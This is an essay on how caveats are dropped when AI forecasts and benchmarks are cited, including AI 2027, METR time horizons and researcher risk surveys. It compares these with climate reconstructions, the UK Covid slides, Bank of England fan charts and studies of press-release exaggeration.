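In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about an imaginary company that automates its own research and builds superhuman AI in 2027. *AI 2027* has two endings, describes its story as one of many possible futures, and compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go. Many people still took the title as the group's forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027.

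In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note near the top of its page saying that 2027 had been its authors' modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A forecaster's median is the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It can be years later than the mode, because AGI can't arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 17% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027, but the forecaster sees only a 27% chance of AGI by the end of that year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

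At publication, the project's contributors disagreed a good deal about the date. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had a median of 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. The authors are partly to blame for the confusion, since they put the mode in the title and waited more than seven months to add the note.

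In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. One of its methods extended METR's time horizons with a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1 - 0.9^{\,n}}{1 - 0.9} = 10\,T\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n})$$

The total time never exceeds 10*T*, however many doublings *n* includes. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. titotal showed that the forecast date therefore hardly depended on how capable models were at the start. On this curve, reaching a horizon of one working month takes about 28 months from a horizon of 15 minutes and about 36 months from 15 seconds. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take 42 and 69 months.

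titotal also objected to a graph that the forecasters had shared on social media, in which new models appeared to be following the AI 2027 curve. The published model had not generated that curve, so the apparent match was no test of the model. Lifland replied at length and accepted some of the corrections. More than a year later, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) still had a segment on when time horizons go infinite.

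The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the forecasters expected less help from AI in the years before full automation. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that the group had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now forecast superintelligence for 2034.

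Other writers garbled the revision further. Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. But 2027 was the mode, and 2034 was a date for superintelligence, and probably not Kokotajlo's. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected the news coverage that January in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group also switched its forecasting website from Lifland's default settings to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion.

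Voss's article was also badly out of date. It appeared in October 2026, and by then Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier twice. These are the main revisions:

| Date | Milestone | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | About 3–5 years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Several milestones | Slightly earlier |
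| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors now thought 2027 likely |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) distinguishes an automated coder from a superhuman AI researcher. The first has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The second has arrived when the company would prefer its AI alone to the best human researchers in the world without AI. Calling both milestones "AGI" can make the forecast appear to jump by years.

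In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which accompanied the August revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also wrote that disagreement over the shape of the curve could lead to vastly different predictions, much as titotal had complained. They had started to use two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers and AI companies' revenue.

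In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, and warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now believed was under way.

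The post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits both the assumption and the warning. The words "after all" also suggest that 2027 had been the group's central forecast, a misconception the authors had spent part of January correcting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opened with a similar remark by Kokotajlo but went on to explain that most people in the field expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

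The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some readers were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Someone who read only the headlines would have seen the date move from 2027 to 2034 and back, although Kokotajlo's own medians moved much less.

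### The compute trend of 2018

An older chart shows how long people can keep citing a simplified trend after its data ends. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*. They estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The data ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend might well continue for a while, but noted that cost and physics would eventually limit it.

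Stanford University's 2019 AI Index report said that compute "has been doubling every 3.4 months" since 2012, although the last data point was then two years old. Many articles compared this rate with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Some also used the 3.4-month figure to describe how fast AI was improving, although the chart plotted only compute, which is an input.

Later researchers found slower growth. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues analyzed 123 systems and estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and about every ten months for the largest models since late 2015. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute was growing four to five times a year, or doubling every five to six months.

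The difference between the two doubling times compounds. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 200,000 if it doubles every 3.4 months, and about 1,000 if it doubles every six. Amodei and Hernandez were right that growth was extraordinarily fast, and people could safely cite them for that point. But someone who used the 3.4-month figure to predict the budget of a training run in 2022 could have been wrong by a factor of 200.

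### The 2022 survey of AI researchers

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) responded. Some respondents were asked for the probability that humans' inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Only 162 people answered that question, and their median answer was 10%.

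The result spread as a claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. In a March 2023 essay in The New York Times, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that the survey had asked over 700 researchers and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance. They kept the words about disempowerment, which most later versions dropped, but they combined the number of people who took the survey with the answers of the much smaller group who got this question. That group had 162 people, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell soon pointed out, so half of it was about 81 people.

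Sampling error matters less here than who replied and how the question was worded. With 162 answers, a share of one half has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points if the respondents are typical, but nobody can be sure they are, because five in six of those contacted didn't reply. When AI Impacts instead asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, the median was lower, at 5%, even though that question covers more ways for things to go wrong.

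A larger 2023 survey by the same group, with 2,778 respondents, supports the headline better than its critics might have expected. The median estimates for the chance of extinction or disempowerment were again 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A substantial share of the field therefore took the risk seriously, but "half" was at the top of the range, and "between a third and a half" would have been fairer.

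### The trial of experienced developers

In July 2025 METR published a study that gave AI sceptics a figure to cite. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%, so the data were compatible with a serious slowdown or almost none. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

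Reuters kept the main limit in its headline, which said AI slowed down "some experienced software developers". Shorter versions turned this into "AI makes programmers 19% slower", dropping the confidence interval, the date and the restriction to people working on code they knew intimately, where an assistant can help least. METR had said explicitly that it was making no claim about most developers or about future tools.

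Some sceptical uses of the trial were sounder than the slogan. In *wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, wunan discussed an AI company's report that its heaviest users felt twice as productive with a new model. A commenter didn't believe it, because "the METR downlift study" had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The commenter was relying on the gap between how much people thought AI helped and its measured effect, which bears directly on self-reports. However, the nickname preserves only the direction of the result, and the tools had changed since the trial.

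In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year before but called its data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and its time measurements were unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once.

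Anyone still quoting the 19% slowdown in 2026 was presenting an early-2025 result as current. It would have been even less justified to claim that the same developers were now 18% faster, because the confidence interval for that estimate includes zero and METR itself distrusted the comparison.

### METR's report on Anthropic, November 2026

METR also had to rely partly on self-reports when it tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, and several outlets summarised the result as a doubling of speed.

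That "doubling" combines several estimates. AECI is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate of the speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same comparison under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 times | The result when models from all developers are included |
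| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) | METR's overall judgement about well-specified tasks |

The first range is a statistical interval for one index, and the last is a judgement based on everything the team saw. Zvi conflated them when he described 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, though he also quoted both findings in full.

Most of the coverage kept a range. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gave only the point estimate in its headline but kept the word "benchmark", and the short article included all three ranges. Infobae's Spanish article (2026) opened with "almost double" and gave two ranges further down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed "Pace of progress has doubled" as its first takeaway and quoted the 1.5 to 2.8 interval beneath it.

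*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the small site Bot Mutiny, was the most thorough. It reported the 1.4 figure along with METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. That figure matters to anyone who wants to generalise from Anthropic to the whole industry.

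An Associated Press story, which NDTV reprinted as *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, gave no numerical range, but it said the report was "peppered with caveats" and explained the important ones. The speed-up might be confined to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. Readers could learn more from these explanations than from an unexplained interval, but not how far the true figure might be from two.

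News outlets were less careful with the caveats about other findings. METR had seen no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding had changed several times and it wasn't confident. NDTV reported that the researchers "found there were no 'bottlenecks'", and The Indian Express labelled a takeaway "No bottlenecks". Failing to find an obstacle in eleven weeks is a much weaker result than finding that none exists. Infobae did report METR's doubts.

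An informal poll on the company's Slack lost its caveats in much the same way. The Indian Express reported that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. EconoTimes called this the high end of the estimates and added that METR gave the answers little weight because staff had put little thought into them. The developer trial had already given good reason to be cautious about such answers.

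Nearly everyone reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, a caveat that was newsworthy in itself. The redaction also limits the value of all the other caveats, because outsiders can't check whether METR chose sensible ranges.

### Charts built on other charts

Within days of METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used it in their November forecast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Raising METR's twofold estimate to the power of 0.8 gives almost exactly that number. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3 and 2.4 for its high figure of 3, and this range does not include the uncertainty in the 80% guess.

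They then ran their forecasting model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, their earliest date. That date depends on Anthropic's test scores, METR's judgement of the overall speed-up, its guess about AI's share, and a model whose predictions had just been far off. They checked the result with simpler methods, but several of those start from similar data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

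People have also used capability indices to infer time horizons that METR has not measured. Naam describes a rule of thumb from models with both kinds of score, in which about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index go with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. In general form the conversion is

$$h = h_0 \times 2^{(S - S_0)/k}$$

where *h*₀ and *S*₀ are the horizon and index score of a model that METR has tested, *S* is the new model's score, and *k* is the number of points per doubling. Any error in *h*₀ passes straight into the answer. Errors in the score or in *k* enter through the exponent, and they grow as the new model moves further beyond the tested ones.

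The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* used this kind of conversion to estimate Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 87 hours. It converted the rise in index score since Claude Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings and applied them to Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours. METR itself reported only "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview.

But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and applying the same 2.86 doublings to it gives 36 to 480 hours, or roughly one to twelve working weeks. If the number of doublings were also off by a fifth, the central figure alone could be between 59 and 129 hours. The post did acknowledge that METR's tasks might not reflect the complexity of real ones, but "87 hours" still looks like a measurement made to the nearest hour.

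Mixing indices adds another source of error. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But he had noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's, perhaps because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks while maths drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's, so a conversion fitted to one may not work for the other. Both indices are also weighted towards tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that a speed-up found on such tasks may be less general than the headline numbers suggest.

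Naam compared the horizons inferred from the index with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He found that models reached an 80% success rate on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He estimated that the original AI 2027 curve was more than 100 times too high.

This is strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as a description of office work. But the ratios have their own caveats. The first is that one side of the comparison uses derived horizons, not METR measurements. Naam's ratios imply derived 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's, while the longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Mythos Preview. Some of the gap may therefore come from the conversion rather than from a difference between benchmarks and real work.

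The two sides may also measure task length differently, because a company is more likely than METR to count the hours its own specialists would need. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about two- to sevenfold. Naam mentions this difference and cites an estimate of up to tenfold, but he compares that estimate with the whole gap instead of dividing the gap by it.

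The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Google published data for only one period, so its data can't support his claim that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures cover several months, but its staff choose what to give the models. If they hand over harder work over time, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat even as the models improve. Naam also had little to say about Anthropic, where the reported acceleration took place, because it had not released comparable figures.

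Naam's hundredfold figure for AI 2027 is the least fair of the three. The curve came from a fast scenario, not the authors' median forecast, and it projected progress on METR-style software tasks. As Naam acknowledges, the authors had warned that real work might be very different.

Naam called graphs of AI progress wrong. Unusually, Hanania made a more cautious claim when he shared a chart from Naam's essay, writing only that such graphs "can potentially be misleading".

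## Earlier charts in climate science, epidemiology and central banking

No official body has investigated how METR's chart or *AI 2027* lost their caveats, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, bloggers and the people who made the chart and *AI 2027*. Official bodies have examined three older charts: a reconstruction of past temperatures, a projection of Covid deaths and the Bank of England's inflation forecasts.

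### The hockey stick

Widespread thermometer records go back only about 150 years. To estimate earlier temperatures, scientists use proxies, which are natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium* (Mann, Bradley and Hughes, 1999) measured how a set of proxies varied with thermometer readings between 1902 and 1980, then used that relationship to estimate the hemisphere's average temperature in every year back to 1000. The curve drifts down for nine centuries and rises sharply in the twentieth, which is why people call it the hockey stick.

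The paper's full title ends with "Inferences, Uncertainties, and Limitations", and its main chart has a shaded band of two standard errors on either side of the curve. For the years before 1400, Mann and colleagues had only 12 of the roughly 100 proxy series available for later periods, and they warned in the abstract that this ruled out decisive conclusions. The reconstruction failed its statistical checks without one North American tree-ring series, which they had adjusted because some high-altitude trees had grown faster than local temperatures could explain. An error band can't fully capture this problem, because calculating it requires assuming that tree growth tracked temperature in the same way throughout.

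They still concluded that the 1990s were likely the hemisphere's warmest decade, and 1998 its warmest year, in at least a millennium. Their estimate for the latest decade was 0.34°C above the warmest decade before 1900, a gap of nearly two standard errors. That is good evidence that any particular earlier decade was cooler, but there were about ninety earlier decades, and any one of them could have been warmer than estimated.

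The University of Massachusetts, where two of the three researchers worked, headlined its press release "1998 Was Warmest Year of Millennium". The headline omitted "likely" and "Northern Hemisphere", though the text underneath included the phrase "strongly suggesting" and mentioned statistical uncertainties. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) featured the chart prominently in its Third Assessment Report. RealClimate (2006), a blog whose contributors include Mann, pointed out that the IPCC's version showed the error margins. The IPCC also described the finding about 1998 as "likely", its term for a probability above 66%.

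The error band therefore survived the chart's most important republication, and people misread the chart anyway. In 2006 a committee that the US National Research Council had set up at the request of Congress reported, in National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), that many people had taken the result as definitive evidence that humans caused recent warming. The committee said that such reconstructions are only one of several lines of evidence for that, and not the main one. It graded the claims separately:

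| Claim | Committee's confidence |
|---|---|
| The last few decades of the 20th century were the warmest in 400 years | High |
| They were the warmest in 1,000 years | Lower, but "plausible" |
| The 1990s were the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year in 1,000 years | Lower still |
| Any statement about the average temperature before about 900 | Very little |

The university had put one of the study's least certain claims in its headline. But the committee also found that newer evidence, including other reconstructions and the melting of ice caps, supported the study's main result. Two years later, Mann's group followed the committee's suggestions in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008), used a much larger set of proxies and again found recent warmth unusual.

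At the press conference, the committee's chair, Gerald North, remarked that the uncertainties before 1600 had not been communicated as clearly as they could have been. The journal Nature misreported this as the committee's conclusion. Bradley, Hughes and Mann replied in *Authors were clear about hockey-stick uncertainties* (2006) that the report contained no such statement. They blamed the confusion on "poor communication by others", who had used their chart without its reservations. Their original paper supports their account, but the press release doesn't, as Climate Audit, a blog critical of their work, soon pointed out in *It's Hard to Imagine…* (2006).

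### The World Meteorological Organization cover

People often confuse the hockey stick with a chart on the cover of a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) statement, also from 1999. Phil Jones of the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit prepared that chart from several temperature reconstructions, including one by his colleague Keith Briffa. Briffa's series relied on the density of tree rings, which in some northern forests declined in the later twentieth century while thermometers showed warming. Jones cut the series off at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings. In November 2009 somebody released about 1,000 of the unit's emails without permission. In one of them, Jones described using a "trick" to "hide the decline".

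Many people took this as an admission about the hockey stick. But Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, explains that Mann's data included very few series of this type, and his reconstruction had no decline to remove. The hockey stick charts in the 1999 paper and the IPCC report also labelled the thermometer readings separately.

The university commissioned an inquiry under Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) accepted that "trick" can mean a clever method and found the scientists' rigour and honesty "not in doubt". They did not object in principle to cutting a series short or joining it to thermometer data, but they called the cover chart misleading because neither step was made plain in the figure, its caption or the text. The caption mentioned that the chart used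 both proxies and instrumental records, but readers couldn't tell where one gave way to the other.

The omission was important because if trees failed to register warming after 1960, they might also have failed to register warm periods centuries earlier, and the declining line showed readers that possibility. Readers of the hockey stick could still find the uncertainty band in the paper, but the WMO cover was published without its caveat, so even careful readers could not recover it from the chart.

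Russell and colleagues justified their verdict partly by the chart's later "iconic significance". RealClimate (2010) disputed this, saying the cover had been completely obscure until the emails came out. If so, the omission misled few people at first and did most of its damage ten years later, when it looked like concealment. Russell's inquiry also criticised the unit for a consistent lack of openness, which probably added to the suspicion.

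By then the IPCC had changed its presentation. Its 2007 report plotted many reconstructions together and shaded their combined uncertainty, so readers could see how far the reconstructions disagreed. Russell and colleagues called this a significant advance on the 2001 report. They also said that any single line was "only a partial statement" about past temperatures, and suggested a more rigorous statistical method for combining the lines.

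### The Covid slides of October 2020

On Saturday 31 October 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second lockdown for England. At the same press conference his chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, presented charts of what might happen without one. One slide showed winter scenarios from four modelling groups. The highest curve, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, reached about 4,000 deaths a day, roughly four times the peak of the first wave.

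The chart in the UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) had plenty of caveats. It was labelled "early working analysis", assumed no changes in policy or behaviour, and had a note in capitals that the curves were "NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS". The slide also gave the date of the scenarios, the week of 9 October, so a viewer could have worked out that they were three weeks old. But the government had not published the data and assumptions behind the curves, and the slide did not indicate how likely any of the scenarios was.

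The projections were already old enough to test. In *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, Howdon and Heneghan (2020) read the values for 1 November off the chart and compared them with actual deaths, which were averaging just over 200 a day.

| Model | Deaths projected for 1 November | Approximate multiple of the actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 | 5 |
| Imperial College London | 486 | 2.4 |
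| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 266 | 1.3 |
| Warwick | 234 | 1.2 |

The Cambridge curve, the source of the number that people remembered, was too high, and officials could have found this out before the press conference by checking it against the daily death figures. The scenarios assumed no new restrictions, and England had introduced some in mid-October, but these could have prevented few deaths by 1 November because people who die of Covid usually do so weeks after infection.

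The government did issue a correction that week, but to different slides, the six-week projections of deaths and hospital admissions that the modellers had produced on 28 October. City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reported that officials had found an error and cut the upper ends of both ranges by a third. The worst case for deaths became 1,010 a day by 8 December, which implies an original figure of about 1,500. MPs had approved the lockdown before the correction. In the debate, the former prime minister Theresa May had asked whether the government was choosing figures to support its policy.

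The case for a lockdown didn't depend on the 4,000 figure. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies scientific comment to journalists, noted that hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days and that newer projections still had the second wave exceeding the first. The correction weakened the comparison between the two waves, since the new upper limit was about level with the April peak. In January 2021, after a more infectious variant had spread, the UK recorded more than 1,000 deaths a day for weeks. The Cambridge curve was still wrong about the autumn, and it didn't account for the variant.

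The Office for Statistics Regulation, the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, responded on 5 November, five days after the press conference. Its main complaint was about transparency rather than the accuracy of the models. According to HuffPost UK's *UK Stats Watchdog Criticises Government For Hiding Covid Data*, it warned that failing to promptly provide the data behind the slides had "the potential to confuse the public". The authority's chair also raised the matter directly with Vallance. The office acknowledged the pressure on government advisers in a letter to England's chief medical officer, *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*.

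Vallance had already told MPs that he regretted any public concern caused by how he had presented the scenario, The Independent reported in *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’*. On 9 November the health minister Lord Bethell told the House of Lords that the regulator was "100% right", according to Hansard (2020), the official record of Parliament. The regulator did not need to settle which model was best. It asked for something the government could supply at once, and the minister had no good reason to refuse.

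### The Bank of England's fan charts

Since the 1990s the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts. Each has a dark central band with lighter bands on either side, which spread out as the forecast goes further into the future. If the same economic conditions occurred 100 times, the Bank would expect inflation to fall in the darkest band 30 times and somewhere in the fan 90 times. In the other ten cases it could be anywhere outside the fan, just as a hurricane can travel outside its forecast cone.

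For most of their history the fans could also be lopsided. The Bank joined two halves of bell curves with different widths at the single most likely value. If σ₁ is the width below that value and σ₂ the width above it, then

$$P(\text{inflation above the most likely value}) = \frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}$$

If the upper half of the forecast range is one and a half times as wide as the lower, inflation has a 60% chance of ending up above the most likely value. Someone who assumed the chance was 50% would be making the same mistake as readers who took the date in *AI 2027* for a median.

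In late 2022 inflation passed 10%, far above the range in the fan charts the Bank of England had drawn the year before. The Bank's governing body then asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended eliminating fan charts. He thought they had "weak conceptual foundations", got little attention from the public and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly. City A.M.'s *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* added that the fans had grown wider.

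A wide fan isn't a fault if the future is that uncertain, but the way the Bank constructed its fans is harder to defend. In *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, defends fan charts because they show a range of plausible outcomes and remind people that point forecasts are fragile. But he concedes that the Bank had mixed a statistical distribution based on past errors with ad hoc judgements. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of a fan's shape came from the Bank's record and how much from its committee's opinions. The economics blog eomics agreed with some of Bernanke's criticism but thought scrapping the charts might go too far.

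The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. It admitted that fan charts had not communicated risks to the public effectively, but it wanted to consider whether scenarios could replace them. In October 2025, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues announced a compromise in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*. The Bank would keep fan charts "for now" and base them on its past forecast errors, and the committee would describe its own views about the balance of risks in words. This addressed the mixture that Taylor described, but it did not make the public more likely to look at the charts.

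In April 2026 the Bank went further and replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of the uncertainty caused by the Iran war (Reuters, 2026). In the mildest, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5%. Taylor says the reaction was mostly positive, but he points out that none of the three was the committee's best guess and that scenarios can't supply a probability distribution. The most alarming scenario could become the news, as happened with the Covid slide, which also showed several curves without probabilities. A fan chart at least makes it clear that its outer edge is unlikely.

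### How AI charts compare

In both the climate case and METR's chart, the broad trend was more reliable than the newest record, but the record made a better headline. Much like the Covid slide, *AI 2027* had a memorable number but nothing equally prominent to show how likely it was.

The Bank can base the width of a fan on its own past errors, because it has published inflation forecasts for about three decades and can compare each one with later official statistics. AI forecasters don't have a long series of past errors to use this way. The main milestones in the AI Futures Project's forecasts have not come due yet, and METR changes its tests as models outgrow them.

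AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees British official statistics and comments on how the government uses data. The office might well object if a minister misused figures from the government's own AI Security Institute, but its remit doesn't cover a Californian non-profit's chart or a venture capital firm's blog post. Even a regulator with wider powers would have trouble finding someone responsible to contact. One presenter who was accountable to Parliament showed the Covid slides at a single press conference, while METR's chart spread through thousands of posts by people with no such accountability.

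Inquiries as slow as those into climate charts would suit AI charts badly. The National Research Council reported seven years after the hockey stick paper, and Russell and colleagues reported eleven years after the WMO cover. METR replaced its first chart within a year, so a committee that took seven years would be reviewing a chart no longer in use.

Both climate inquiries criticised the researchers but also helped them. One found that later evidence supported the hockey stick's main result, and the other cleared Jones and his colleagues of dishonesty. When critics such as Witkin attack METR's chart, METR can only publish more data and argue its own case.

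## Studies of where caveats disappear and why authors omit them

An inquiry examines one chart at a time, but researchers have also compared hundreds or thousands of scientific claims with later versions of them to find out how often caveats disappear and at which step. Two older accounts from the sociology of science suggest what such comparisons might find.

### Two accounts from sociology

In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) studied a hormone research laboratory in California and sorted scientists' statements by how heavily they were qualified. Some were open guesses, some came with phrases such as "this group has reported that", and some were flat assertions. The most secure facts were so familiar that nobody bothered to state them. A claim becomes a fact as other scientists repeat it and drop the words about who found it and how. By the end, according to TU Delft's course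 summary of the book, also titled *Laboratory Life*, no trace of the original statement remains and the fact looks as if it had always been there.

This account predicts that claims from AI charts lose their qualifiers gradually. "METR estimates that its 50% horizon on software tasks has doubled about every seven months" would first become "AI task length doubles every seven months", and then an unstated premise in an argument about something else. Some of this has happened, as Sequoia based dates on the doubling time, and a news summary omitted the attribution for a doubling time that was also wrong.

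But many caveats disappeared in a single step, some of them in METR's own launch post. The bigger difference is that qualifications fell away in Latour and Woolgar's laboratory because the colleagues best placed to challenge a claim had stopped doing so, while specialists kept adding qualifications to the time-horizon trend. METR's note on modelling choices and Nguyen and Fithian's analysis both appeared after people had spent a year reposting the trend as settled. Latour and Woolgar describe the change in wording well, but experts never reached the agreement that is supposed to produce it.

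Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied missile guidance systems, argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that people who are committed to a technology but only use it have the fewest doubts about it. The people who produce a result have more doubts because they know its weak points. Outsiders who distrust the institution, or prefer a rival technology, have the most. If you plot uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users sit in a dip, which is the trough.

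This predicts that METR staff will be cautious, investors and AI company employees will be confident, and critics will be dismissive. The public record fits fairly well. Kwa and Rein stressed how noisy the measurements were, while Sequoia's partners, who only used the trend, extrapolated it to tasks that take a century of human work. Marcus and Davis dismissed the vertical axis altogether.

Some cases don't fit the theory neatly. METR's launch thread came from the people who should have been most cautious, and its staff have always been more confident about the slope than about any single data point. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on time horizons, yet conceded that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. It's also easy to make the theory fit by deciding afterwards who counts as a producer and who as a user. Public warnings are weak evidence of private doubt, because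 an organisation whose only product is careful measurement has good reason to sound careful. A better test would be to ask investors, critics and METR's staff for a 95% range for the same model's time horizon, and compare the widths.

Pei and Jurgens (2021) provide some indirect evidence from a much larger sample. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, they analysed 265,758 findings from 55,178 paper abstracts and found that papers with more authors used more certain language. One explanation they offer is MacKenzie's, that large teams include more people who were some distance from the experiment. The data can't distinguish this from the possibility that large teams run bigger studies and have more people checking them, which would justify the extra certainty.

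### Press releases and news

The best-known count of exaggeration comes from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. Coders spent three to four hours comparing the claims in each press release with those in its journal article and news stories. Where a study had found only a correlation, they rated how strongly each version stated the main claim on a seven-point scale. The scale ranks "wine is associated with cancer" below "wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "wine increases cancer risk". A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the journal article's.

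| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about humans from animal, cell or simulation studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

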